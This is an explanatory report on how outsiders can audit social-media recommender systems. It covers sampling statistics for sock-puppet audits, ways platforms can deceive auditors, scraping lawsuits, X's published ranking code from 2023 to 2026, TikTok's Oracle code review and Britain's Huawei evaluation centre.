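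All of these figures are calculated as if posts were drawn independently, but posts in the same feed are not. A recommender learns from each user, so one teenager may see many self-harm videos while most see none. Stray and colleagues cite several studies that found that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy material is fairly rare and that most users don't encounter it.

The table keeps the overall rate at 1 in 1,000 but concentrates the harm among fewer users. The last column shows how many users an auditor would have to pick at random for a 95% chance of including at least one who is affected.

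| Share of users affected | Harmful share of an affected user's feed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 2 | 1,497 |

Collecting more posts from the same accounts does little to improve an estimate of the overall rate of harm when the harm is concentrated among a few users. Statisticians adjust for the similarity of posts within a feed by dividing the number of posts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of posts per account and *ρ* measures that similarity. When 1% of users see all the harm, *ρ* is about 0.1, and 3,000 posts from one account provide about as much information about the overall rate as ten independently sampled posts. If 120 accounts were a random sample of users, there would be a 30% chance that none of them was affected, however many posts the auditor collected.

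Auditors choose how sock puppets behave, so the accounts are not a random sample of users. An auditor who suspects that the feed harms teenagers who linger on sad videos can build accounts that do the same, and may find the problem within a day. But the auditor has to guess the right behaviour, and the result won't show how many real teenagers behave that way.

### If the platform recognises the auditor

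Ye and colleagues ran new accounts through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The accounts followed only political and media accounts, or nobody, and read 500 to 700 posts per session without reacting to any. Most of these choices made the experiment better controlled, but together they made the accounts easy to recognise. A platform that suspected an audit could block such accounts or quietly give them a cleaner feed than other users get. It might also treat them differently without meaning to deceive anyone, because its anti-spam system flags accounts that behave like this.

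Research on whether an auditor could detect manipulation mostly studies systems simpler than a feed, in which a model gives yes-or-no answers and the auditor checks whether two groups of people get "yes" equally often. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor whose only source is an interface the platform controls cannot tell when the platform has altered its answers to pass the test. The altered answers can look exactly like those of an honest platform with a fair model, so asking more questions doesn't help.

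An auditor can detect manipulation by comparing a platform's answers with a second source that the platform doesn't control, even an imperfect one. In one experiment on census data, the method of matching the two sources was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest platform would produce mismatches in about 5.8% of comparisons. If a platform altered 10% of its answers, mismatches would rise to about 14.6%, and with enough comparisons the auditor could tell the two cases apart. The audit detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries. But the auditor has to measure the matching error independently, because a platform that can influence that figure can pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

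The auditor must also keep the reference data secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. They also point out that regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the platform time to prepare.

An auditor can use secret reference data by hiding check questions, whose true answers it already knows, among the other questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the chance of catching a platform that alters *m* of *n* answers. In the simplest case, where all *k* check questions are used, the chance is 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ. If a platform alters 20 answers in 1,000, 50 check questions catch it 64% of the time and 150 catch it 95% of the time. Small, well-chosen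 changes can be enough to hide unfairness, so the paper proposes a protocol that prevents the platform from tailoring its changes to the audit questions. The platform then has to alter far more answers, which is more burdensome and easier to detect.

A platform can also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that must keep the answers it gave the auditor but may change all its others. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than choosing them at random.

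Pooling results from many auditors is also risky, because one of them may be working for the platform. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes comparing each auditor's new reports with that auditor's own past ones, so that honest auditors aren't penalized for having unusual data.

Donated data is the obvious second source for feeds, provided the platform can't tell which users are donors. Personalisation makes it harder to compare donors' feeds with those of sock puppets, because even an honest platform shows different people different posts. The auditor would need sock puppets that closely match real donors, and a good estimate of how much the feeds of such similar accounts normally differ.

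Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues cite researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data. A faulty API could produce the same discrepancies as deliberate manipulation, so neither case proves an attempt to deceive.

### Bans, blocked accounts and lawsuits

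Platforms can also stop an audit by enforcing their terms of service, which commonly ban scraping and fake accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including Laura Edelson, whose browser extension let volunteers donate the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the project broke its rules on scraping and put users' privacy at risk. A platform can disable accounts without a court order, and a researcher without an account cannot see a personalised feed.

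In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped tweets for reports on hate speech. X said the scraping broke its terms and that it lost millions of dollars when advertisers left because of the reports. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* reported that he found the First Amendment protected CCDH's activity. X appealed. The Knight Institute, which supports CCDH in the case, says on its page *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* that the appeal court heard arguments on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* described the judges as sceptical of X's claims.

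Bright Data, a commercial scraper, also won twice in early 2024 against Meta and X, which had each sued it for scraping, according to the law professor Guy Rub in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. In the X case, Judge William Alsup objected that X was trying to give itself a kind of copyright over posts its users had made public, Courthouse News reported. He let X ask for permission to amend its complaint.

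None of this gives researchers a general right to scrape. CCDH won because the only losses X could point to came from what CCDH had published, and X has since changed its terms in a way that may avoid this problem. The Knight Institute reported that users must now agree to pay $15,000 if they break the terms by viewing more than a million posts in a day. The January 2026 version, quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, sets the amount at $15,000 per million posts.

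The audit by Ye and colleagues would have stayed under that limit, at roughly 240,000 to 360,000 posts a day. But an auditor using 1,497 accounts at the same pace to look for harm that affects 0.2% of users would view at least three million posts a day and could owe $45,000 a day. Researchers in the EU are better placed because the DSA gives eligible researchers a right to a platform's public data. In a preliminary finding from July 2024, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the European Commission objected to X's ban on scraping by eligible researchers.

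### Which claims an outside test can settle

Outside tests work well for disproving absolute claims. If a company says it never recommends gambling videos to accounts registered to 14-year-olds, one recorded example refutes the claim, though finding none does not prove it.

Outside tests can also measure common differences between feeds. If a platform setting or browser extension can change the feed, a randomised experiment can show how the feed affects its users. Outside tests work much less well for rare or concentrated harms. They cannot test claims about what the company knew, or about internal settings unless a setting leaves an obvious trace in the feed.

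Even the best of these experiments reveal little about why the system produced the feed it did. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts relative to the chronological feed. X may have written a rule to favour them, or its models may have predicted that they would get more reactions. The second explanation would fit the finding that posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Ye and colleagues suggest that X's reported preference for paying accounts may have helped political influencers, but they could not test this with their data. Any of these causes could produce the same pattern in the feed.

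An outsider can sometimes narrow the possibilities, for instance by publishing the same posts from matched accounts with and without a paid badge. This test could show whether the badge matters, but not why, and X could change its system partway through without telling anyone.

Researchers have rarely been able to inspect algorithms directly. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Researchers had read source code in only one of them, which concerned news apps, not a recommender.

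## The code X published, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and August 2026, X voluntarily published more and more of its recommender's source code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The company was still called Twitter when the releases began. Bekavac and Mayer describe it as the first very large platform to publish at this level of detail. Readers got no access to staff, logs or the live service, so the releases are a good test of how much an auditor can learn from code alone.

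### March 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published the code that gathered, ranked and filtered posts for the For You feed. Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, wrote that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The code Twitter released in 2023 didn't contain enough for an outside audit. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, found that key parameters, input features and model weights were absent or abstracted, and that the release included no data. Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023) quoted a critic who called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

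Readers found the ranking weights in a documentation file in a companion repository. According to Bekavac and Mayer, one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author engaged with it. The NYU centre gives the first figure as 27 retweets, and a retweet counted twice as much as a like. The code boosted paying subscribers' posts by a factor of 4 for viewers who followed them and 2 for everyone else. It also let those posts reach strangers without the usual requirement that someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author.

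Weights like these go out of date quickly because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out, platforms change them often. Twitter revised the file once soon after the release. Musk said at the time that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Over the next two and a half years, the public repository received two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

### September 2025

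The September 2025 update was a single batch of changes that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. The main addition was a layer in which Grok, X's language model, reads each post and attaches 13 annotations. Some are safety labels, such as spam or gore. Others rate the post's quality, with measures such as a "slop" score, or give its topic or political leaning. The explicit boosts for paying authors were gone or remained in code that no longer ran.

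All 30 ranking weights defaulted to 0.0, and X did not publish the live values. The release also lacked the ranking models and Grok's prompts, the written instructions for judging a post. Bekavac and Mayer expect any large platform to withhold such things to protect trade secrets and to stop coordinated groups from evading moderation. They add that outsiders cannot tell from the release whether either reason justifies a particular omission.

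### The audit of the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer published their audit in November 2026, but it covers the September 2025 code, not the rewritten system that X began to publish in January 2026. They had already started the audit by then, and X's Help Center still pointed to the older repository.

That repository holds about 615,000 lines. Reading them in order would be impractical, and a reader who managed it would still miss the settings and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore began with the finished timeline and worked backwards:

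1. They listed the components that X's public statements described as live or recently changed, such as Grok and the paid badge.
2. They found the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each of those components.
3. They checked whether the For You feed could still reach each component, and set aside code that nothing used.
4. They traced every signal a component relies on to its source, until they found the source in the release or the trail left the release.
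5. They graded each component by how much of it a reader can inspect, and recorded each place where the trail ended.

They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, then checked each claim themselves against an archived copy of the code.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula for an account's reputation score |
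| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values the live service uses | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model, and the signals that come back | Grok's annotations |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation score shows what full inspectability is worth. X first calculates an account's PageRank, a measure of how well connected the account is in the network of follows, and then converts it:

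reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounded and kept between 0 and 100

A reader can work out from this that a tenfold increase in PageRank adds about 12 points to an account's reputation score. But the 2025 feed uses that score only as an input to a ranking model, which the release does not include, so the reader can't calculate how the increase would affect the position of the account's posts in the feed.

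### One reply, from retrieval to the feed

Bekavac and Mayer trace how the code scores a single reply, written by a paying user, for a viewer who does not follow that user.

The system must first retrieve the reply from one of about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Unpublished settings determine which of these sources run and how many posts each supplies. The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it before. The published code shows both rules in full. Next, other services add the author's paid status, a measure of how well the post fits the viewer's interests and, if the Grok layer is on, Grok's annotations. The published code includes the requests to these services but not the services themselves.

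A model called Navi predicts the probability of 15 reactions, and the code combines them with the missing weights into a base score. It then multiplies that score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

base score × 0.75 × 0.75 = base score × 0.5625

Other things being equal, the reply needs a base score about 1.78 times as high (1 ÷ 0.5625) to rank equally with an original post from an account the viewer follows. Few results from the release are this precise, and even this one depends on two default values that X can override without changing the published code.

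If X has turned on Grok's filters, they may still remove the reply at this point. Otherwise the system mixes it with other posts and about twenty modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts. One module is a video carousel from a product for which X published no code.

### Thirteen gaps and thirty-six false ones

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release. Because of these gaps, nobody can tell from the code how much the paid badge counts, how Grok's labels affect moderation, or which reactions the system rewards.

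The code gives the 30 weights a default of zero, which reveals little about how they affect a post's score. It also sets a range for each weight. The weight on reporting a post and two others can only be zero or negative, while five weights on the time a viewer spends with a post can only be zero or positive. The remaining 22 can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader can't tell whether those reactions raise or lower a score. The code can also multiply the weights by a random factor that depends on the user and the day. X left this off by default, but if it were on, an auditor would need both the factor and the weights to reproduce anyone's feed.

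The 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed around one main pipeline, but three pipelines from 2023 stayed in the repository. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 code never defines. The July 2023 version defines all of them, with their default values. They include the 2023 ranking weights, the rule that helped paying authors reach strangers, and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped the reachability check might have counted these parameters as 36 more missing settings, or accused X of filtering out its competitors based on code the feed no longer reached.

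A 2023 service that puts paying users' posts first by default remained connected to the program that sends push notifications. The system also passes the viewer's subscription status to the settings that control ranking, so X could rank posts differently for subscribers, though the code doesn't show whether it does.

An outside test would probably never have found some of the audit's other leads. The code can log how many posts labelled left, right or neutral each viewer received, along with the viewer's user ID, though this logging is off by default. Bekavac and Mayer warn that such counts would make it possible to infer a viewer's political interests, and nothing in the release rules out their use in advertising. Another lead is the table of "evergreen" posts, which X's system uses to build an additional index for retrieving posts. The 2025 update added more evergreen channels, all off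 by default. The release doesn't show who chooses these posts or on what criteria.

Code-level leads like these can complement experiments on the feed. An experiment may show that the feed favours one side, and auditors can then use the code to decide where to look for the cause, such as the sources of posts, the weights, the paid badge or a curated list. Bekavac and Mayer argue that the cause could affect liability, because US and EU law protect platforms from responsibility for users' posts but not for their own design decisions. This is unsettled in the United States, where the Supreme Court has declined to decide whether the protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

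To close the gaps, Bekavac and Mayer ask platforms to publish the values used in their live settings, documentation for language-model components, a list of the code each product runs, and updates that keep pace with the live service. They present their findings as facts about the released code only. Their reachability check follows the connections in that code, which may differ from those in the code X deploys.

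### The rewrite of January and May 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that selects posts and advertisements for users. He said X would do the same every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released the code on 20 January in a new repository. The repository lists a major update dated 15 May, nearly four months later.

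The January code described a rebuilt system. In the README, the file that introduces the repository, X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A hand-engineered feature is a signal that staff design for the model, such as a reputation score. Instead, a transformer called Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict fifteen possible reactions to a post, from liking it to reporting it. X published the formula that combines the predictions, but not the weights.

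Phoenix scores each post independently of the others in its batch, which should help auditors. An auditor with the production model could test posts one at a time, changing a single input and comparing the results. But the January release did not include that model.

The new repository was also far smaller than the old one. Paul's notice on a software site, *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*, put it at about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines. The comparison with the old repository's 615,000 lines is rough because the two cover different ground, but one likely reason for the difference is that a trained model now does work that readable code used to do.

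Researchers criticised the release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave the false impression that someone could use it for an audit. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X had left out the weights "for security reasons", although it had published them in 2023. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may remain biased regardless of the surrounding code. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social platforms at the University of Graz, could not reproduce the recommender because he had the code to run a model but not the model itself. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, also found the code less transparent than it first appeared.

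The 2023 ranker already used predicted probabilities, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's reading of its formula shows, so Lazzaroni overstated the change by describing the rewrite as a move from counting likes to predicting them. The rewrite mainly changed how the system makes those predictions. In 2023 a reader could at least see many of the signals that engineers had chosen to feed the model.

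The May update addressed some of these complaints. X (2026) added a small, two-layer version of Phoenix, a download of about 3 gigabytes, and a program that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish. It also added the code that places advertisements and a service called Grox, which classifies posts and detects spam. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, noted that the code still used a weighted sum, now of 22 reactions. Engineers' choices therefore still shaped the ranking, even after X had removed the hand-engineered features.

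The small model lets outsiders see how the parts work together, but it doesn't reproduce X's rankings. Onyx Digital, a blog that examined the code, quotes X's documentation as saying that production "uses a larger model with more layers and wider embeddings". Someone who switched the author's details in the small model and compared the scores would learn how that model behaves, but the production model might weigh the same details quite differently.

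### How language models change a code audit

Bekavac and Mayer's comparison of the 2023 and 2025 code shows that auditors can learn less about moderation when a language model does part of it. The 2023 release included the training program for a classifier that detected abusive posts. The trained model and its data were missing, but readers could see what kind of model it was and which eight labels it used. A researcher who later got access to it could have studied how it separated abuse from ordinary rudeness. By 2025, some moderation decisions depended on Grok's annotations. The filters that act on these annotations are easy to read, but they don't show how Grok produces them, and the release never defines "spam", "low quality" or "slop".

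A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Muse receives the reason "safety blocklist" when it can't open certain web addresses, but the list includes nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com.

Publishing the prompts would show Grok's instructions, but auditors still could not reproduce its decisions, because the same model can label the same post differently on a second run. X generates a post's annotations once and stores them, so they are the best record of what the filters acted on. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors of such systems will need the prompts and the stored outputs as well as the code.

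Thickstun told Engadget that ranking decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's own engineers don't fully understand. If so, auditors would still have to run experiments to learn what the model does, even if X published everything. Other platforms are making similar changes. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said the company was merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

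### August 2026

X's largest release came on 13 August 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, described it in a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release included the For You code, the filters, the model configuration and, for the first time since 2023, the ranking weights. The repository grew to between 10 and 15 times its previous size. Onyx Digital's *excluded to reduce gameability* puts it at 370,523 lines. Coleman said people could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker, and that X would consider code changes that outsiders proposed.

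The published weights let readers calculate how much each action counts towards a post's score. Social Media Today, summarising an analysis by Business Insider, reports that copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, or 40 times as much as a like, and that a reply is worth about 5. On these figures, a 1% chance that the viewer copies the link adds as much to the score as a 40% chance of a like. A reply now counts about ten times as much as a like, compared with 27 times in 2023.

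X justified publishing the code as a matter of trust, saying in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that people should be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair". Coleman suggested that users give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. Musk said X was seeking criticism to make its recommendations fairer and better. He had argued in January that no other social media company did this, and Engadget agreed that X was the only major network to publish parts of its recommender.

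X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where users can download a list of the labels that may limit the visibility of their account or posts. At first it was open only to a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted ten or more times in the past month. This was a change from X's position in the Mekić case only months earlier, when it had fought to withhold labels on a user's own account.

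An account can lose reach on X even when this page reports no problem. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* examined the part of the code that detects coordinated spam in replies, and found that some accounts can lose reach without receiving a label. The page shows only labels, so these users would see nothing wrong. Because the finding comes from the code, it doesn't show how many accounts are affected, but nobody could have discovered it from the page alone.

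X withheld the prompts for its language models "to reduce gameability of the system", according to a comment in the code quoted by Onyx Digital. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists other omissions, including the production model's trained weights, the ad auction, some rule files and the live retrieval server. X had also replaced several cutoffs for the severity of harmful content with the placeholder 9.99. These omissions fit the security argument better than January's did, because a filter's cutoffs are more useful to a spammer than ranking weights are.

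### What the August release added to the 2025 code

The August release belongs to the rewritten repository, so it doesn't exactly match the 13 gaps in the older one. The table compares Bekavac and Mayer's list with X's descriptions and with *What's missing*.

| Missing from the September 2025 code | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Values of the 30 ranking weights | Closed for the new system, which has its own set of published weights |
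| Switches that turn Grok, Phoenix and other parts on or off | Partly closed: X published the model configuration and the order of the filters |
| Phoenix ranking model | Partly closed: readers have its design and a small version, but not the production model |
| Navi ranking model | Overtaken: Phoenix now ranks the posts |
| Service that scores how well posts match a user's interests | Apparently overtaken by Phoenix's own retrieval, but X withholds the live index |
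| Program and prompts that produce Grok's annotations | Partly closed: X published the Grox code without its prompts |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | Open wherever the prompts contain the definitions |
| Settings and data behind the reputation score; identities of Grok's topic categories; source of the evergreen table; contents of the evergreen video index; source of the non-paid verification badges; video product behind the carousel | Unclear: *What's missing* lists these six neither as published nor as withheld |

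The release fully closes only one of the thirteen gaps, the missing weights, but that gap is an important one. Bekavac and Mayer had asked for them because weights show which behaviour the system rewards, and an auditor can now see this for the date of publication. The weights date from 12 August, according to *What's missing*, and X can change them at any time.

Live experiments are still a problem, because one published set of values can't show which settings each group of users received or how that group's feed changed. *What's missing* also lists no training data among the published parts, so Foroughifar's objection still applies.

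### Whether publication led to gaming

X's releases can be used to test the claim that publishing ranking code helps people manipulate the feed. People have tried to use them that way. After the January release, Engadget found posts of advice on how to go viral, including one with more than 350,000 views. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) offered businesses five strategies and compared the code to a map. *x-algo*, a "growth toolkit" built from the May code, scores users' draft posts and suggests improvements. Business Insider's reading of the August weights became advice on what to post.

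There is little evidence that any of this worked. Thickstun said people giving advice in January "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released". That release had no weights, so tips to post more videos or stick to one subject were mostly guesswork. The *x-algo* toolkit cites the code for its claims, but the citations show only that a mechanism exists. Showing that the toolkit increases reach would require comparing posts written with and without it.

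The August weights provide a better test because they are specific. If people are gaming them, requests to copy a post's link should have become more common after 13 August, and posts with such requests should have reached more people than similar posts without them. Researchers could count the requests without X's help, but X would have to supply the number of links copied and, ideally, its spam-detection results from before and after the release. Until somebody does this, the evidence shows only that publication creates a market for advice, not that it damages the feed.

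X's conduct suggests it thinks the danger of disclosure varies. It published its weights in 2023, withheld them in January 2026 for security reasons, and published them again seven months later, while still withholding prompts and some cutoffs.

### The promise to publish everything

On 15 July 2026, a month before the August release, Musk made the much larger promise that X would make its entire codebase open source, "with no exceptions", once it had finished checking for security vulnerabilities. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, compared the announcement to Groundhog Day, because little had come of the 2023 promise to keep the code up to date.

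Musk's post also addressed the objection, which applies to every release so far, that readers can't tell whether X runs the code it publishes. FOSS Force's *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase* (2026) quotes his pledge to invite third-party reviewers to examine the running system and confirm that it matches the published code. According to *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Musk wrote on 25 July that both the publication and the outside audit would happen in August. IT之家 added that X had not named an auditor, explained how the audit would work or said whether it would keep the published code up to date.

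The August release did not fulfil the promise. X described it as the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline, which is only part of the company's software, and X made exceptions by withholding the prompts, cutoffs and ad auction. When the code came out, readers on Slashdot asked how anyone could know that it was what X actually ran. X does not appear to have announced any outside review of the live system since then.

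## Reading code in a locked room: TikTok's review by Oracle, and US lawsuits

TikTok proposed an outside check of its live service four years before Musk promised one at X. Under its plan, the US technology company Oracle would read TikTok's source code, build the app from it and run the US service on Oracle's servers. TikTok wanted to reassure the US government, which feared that China could use TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or covertly steer what they watched.

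### What Oracle would do

ByteDance negotiated with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks. TikTok submitted its last proposal in August 2022. The government rejected it, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a US ban. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that law in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), which gives the fullest judicial account of the proposal.

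TikTok called its plan Project Texas and put the cost at $1.5 billion, according to Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center*. A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would control Americans' data and content moderation. As the national-security site Lawfare explained, its board would report to CFIUS and not to ByteDance. Code would reach American users in five steps:

1. ByteDance's engineers, some of them in China, would go on writing the code.
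2. They would send each update to a "Dedicated Transparency Center", a secure site that Oracle ran.
3. Oracle would inspect the update, and a second inspector would check that the review had followed the rules.
4. Oracle would compile the approved code, which means turning it into the files that phones and servers run.
5. Oracle would send the app to the app stores, and the recommender would run in Oracle's cloud.

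TikTok promised that no code would run there until it had gone through this review. If TikTok deployed unreviewed code, the government could order a temporary shutdown.

TikTok carried out parts of the plan without waiting for an agreement. By late 2024 the US version of the recommender ran in Oracle's cloud, and TikTok told the appeals court that Oracle had full access to the source code.

TikTok also has Transparency and Accountability Centers, which receive visitors such as journalists. Platformer's reporter met executives there and tried interactive demonstrations of the app and its safety systems. Visitors can learn from the demonstrations how TikTok describes its recommender, but they can't check whether the description is accurate.

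### Two billion lines

The government told the court that Oracle could not review the code properly. ByteDance had said in 2022 that the code was 2 billion lines long, about forty times as long as Microsoft's Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code stayed the same. At the appeal hearing in September 2024, a government lawyer said the code "changed 1,000 times every day", according to PhoneArena's *It could take up to three years to review TikTok's source code*.

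TikTok's expert replied that the comparison with Windows was misleading, because the 2 billion lines covered the servers as well as the app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. Oracle would scan the code with automated tools, compare borrowed open-source components with the public originals, read only selected parts by hand and run the compiled program in a test environment. The proposal gave Oracle 180 days for this first review, after which it would review only the changes.

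Neither timetable would allow people to read all the code carefully. Finishing in three years would mean reviewing about 1.8 million lines a day, and finishing in 180 days would mean about 11 million. One person reading 2,000 lines every working day would need around 4,000 years. Automated scans can find known types of security flaw quickly, but a small change that favours some videos over others may look like ordinary engineering. Both estimates are also old. Bekavac and Mayer have since used language models to trace connections through X's code. Such tools might shorten a review of TikTok's code, although X's repository was about 3,000 times smaller.

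The D.C. Circuit deferred to the government on national security and did not decide which side was right about the review. The government accepted that Oracle could use standard methods and had a 180-day deadline, the court noted, but doubted that the result would be good enough. The court called this a disagreement about judgment, not fact. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law because of the risk to users' data, so it did not need to decide whether a code review could detect manipulation of the feed. The rulings allowed the government to refuse the plan, but they are not evidence that the plan would have failed.

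### What a perfect reading would miss

Some of the government's objections would apply however short the code was. One concerned "heating", a tool TikTok's staff use to promote chosen videos without users being able to tell. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the tool works as described, but not why an employee will later choose a particular video. The government also said that a feed under Chinese influence might look the same as one that reflected popular taste.

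TikTok's expert answered that every heating campaign has an ID number, that USDS would have to approve each one, and that Oracle and another monitor could check the records. This is a good answer on heating, but it relies on logs and approvals rather than on reading code.

The expert also said that the review of the recommender's code was meant to stop anyone from secretly manipulating the recommender once it was running. The review was not necessarily meant to show how the algorithm makes its decisions, which depend largely on videos' content and users' behaviour. So even if the review had worked as TikTok intended, it would not have tested whether the feed was safe for teenagers.

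### The joint venture of 2026

In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put TikTok's US operations into a joint venture, TikTok USDS, majority-owned by American investors. Fortune (2026) wrote that the deal looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. ByteDance licenses its algorithm to the venture. Oracle is the venture's "Trusted Security Partner" and also one of its owners, so it is a less independent reviewer than an outside firm would be.

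The investment firm Silver Lake, another of the owners, posted the terms. The venture will retrain, test and update the recommender on US users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. It will also continually review source code, "assisted by" Oracle. That wording suggests a smaller role for Oracle than in the 2022 plan, under which Oracle itself would inspect everything.

Four months after the deal, Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained to the venture that it had disclosed little about either safeguard. He asked whether it had finished reviewing the original code, which models it would retrain, and what data would flow back to ByteDance. He also warned that ByteDance could hide a change to the algorithm in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to either install the patch at once and risk manipulation, or review it thoroughly and leave users exposed to the security flaw in the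 meantime.

In a separate letter to the company, Markey (2026) asked whether Oracle's employees would read any code themselves or check that the venture had read it. Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. As a result, the public knows more about the plan the government rejected, which was disclosed in court, than about the review now supposed to be under way.

Retraining can change how the recommender ranks videos without changing its code, so a reviewer would also need the training records and a chance to test the retrained model.

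### How to show that the reviewed code is running

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file a machine actually runs. A company could show an auditor harmless source code and run a binary built from something else. To establish deployment match, an auditor has to rule this out:

1. **Freeze the source.** The auditor records a fingerprint, or hash, of every file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. The common method SHA-256 gives 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string.
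2. **Make the build reproducible.** Compiling the same code twice often gives two different binaries, because the compiler inserts the time or processes files in a different order. Engineers have to remove such differences and record the exact compiler, libraries and settings.
3. **Build independently.** The auditor compiles the frozen source on a clean machine that the company does not control.
4. **Compare fingerprints.** If the auditor's binary has the same hash as the company's, the two files are identical, and the company's binary contains nothing that the reviewed source and tools would not produce.
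5. **Check what is deployed.** The company could still run another file. The auditor therefore has to install the binary, supervise its installation or get reliable evidence from the servers, for example from chips that can certify what they run.

Under Oracle's original plan, there would be no separate company binary to compare with the reviewed code, because Oracle would compile that code itself and install the result on servers it controlled. The public would then have to trust Oracle, which would have to make sure that no other server could influence the feed.

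A recommender's ranking weights usually sit outside its code, so the program's hash stays the same when the company changes them. An auditor would therefore have to record hashes of the settings and trained models as well, and repeat the check whenever the settings or models changed.

### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

Britain spent a decade on a review of this kind. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement with the UK government. Its staff examined the Huawei equipment that British telephone networks used. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the centre worked.

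Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the final decision on which products the staff examined, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. When the centre moved in 2018, British security teams and Huawei's headquarters both approved the new building, which the headquarters judged suitable to hold all of the company's source code.

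In 2018 the reviewers, a staff of 38, completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Many were basic errors, such as default passwords. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

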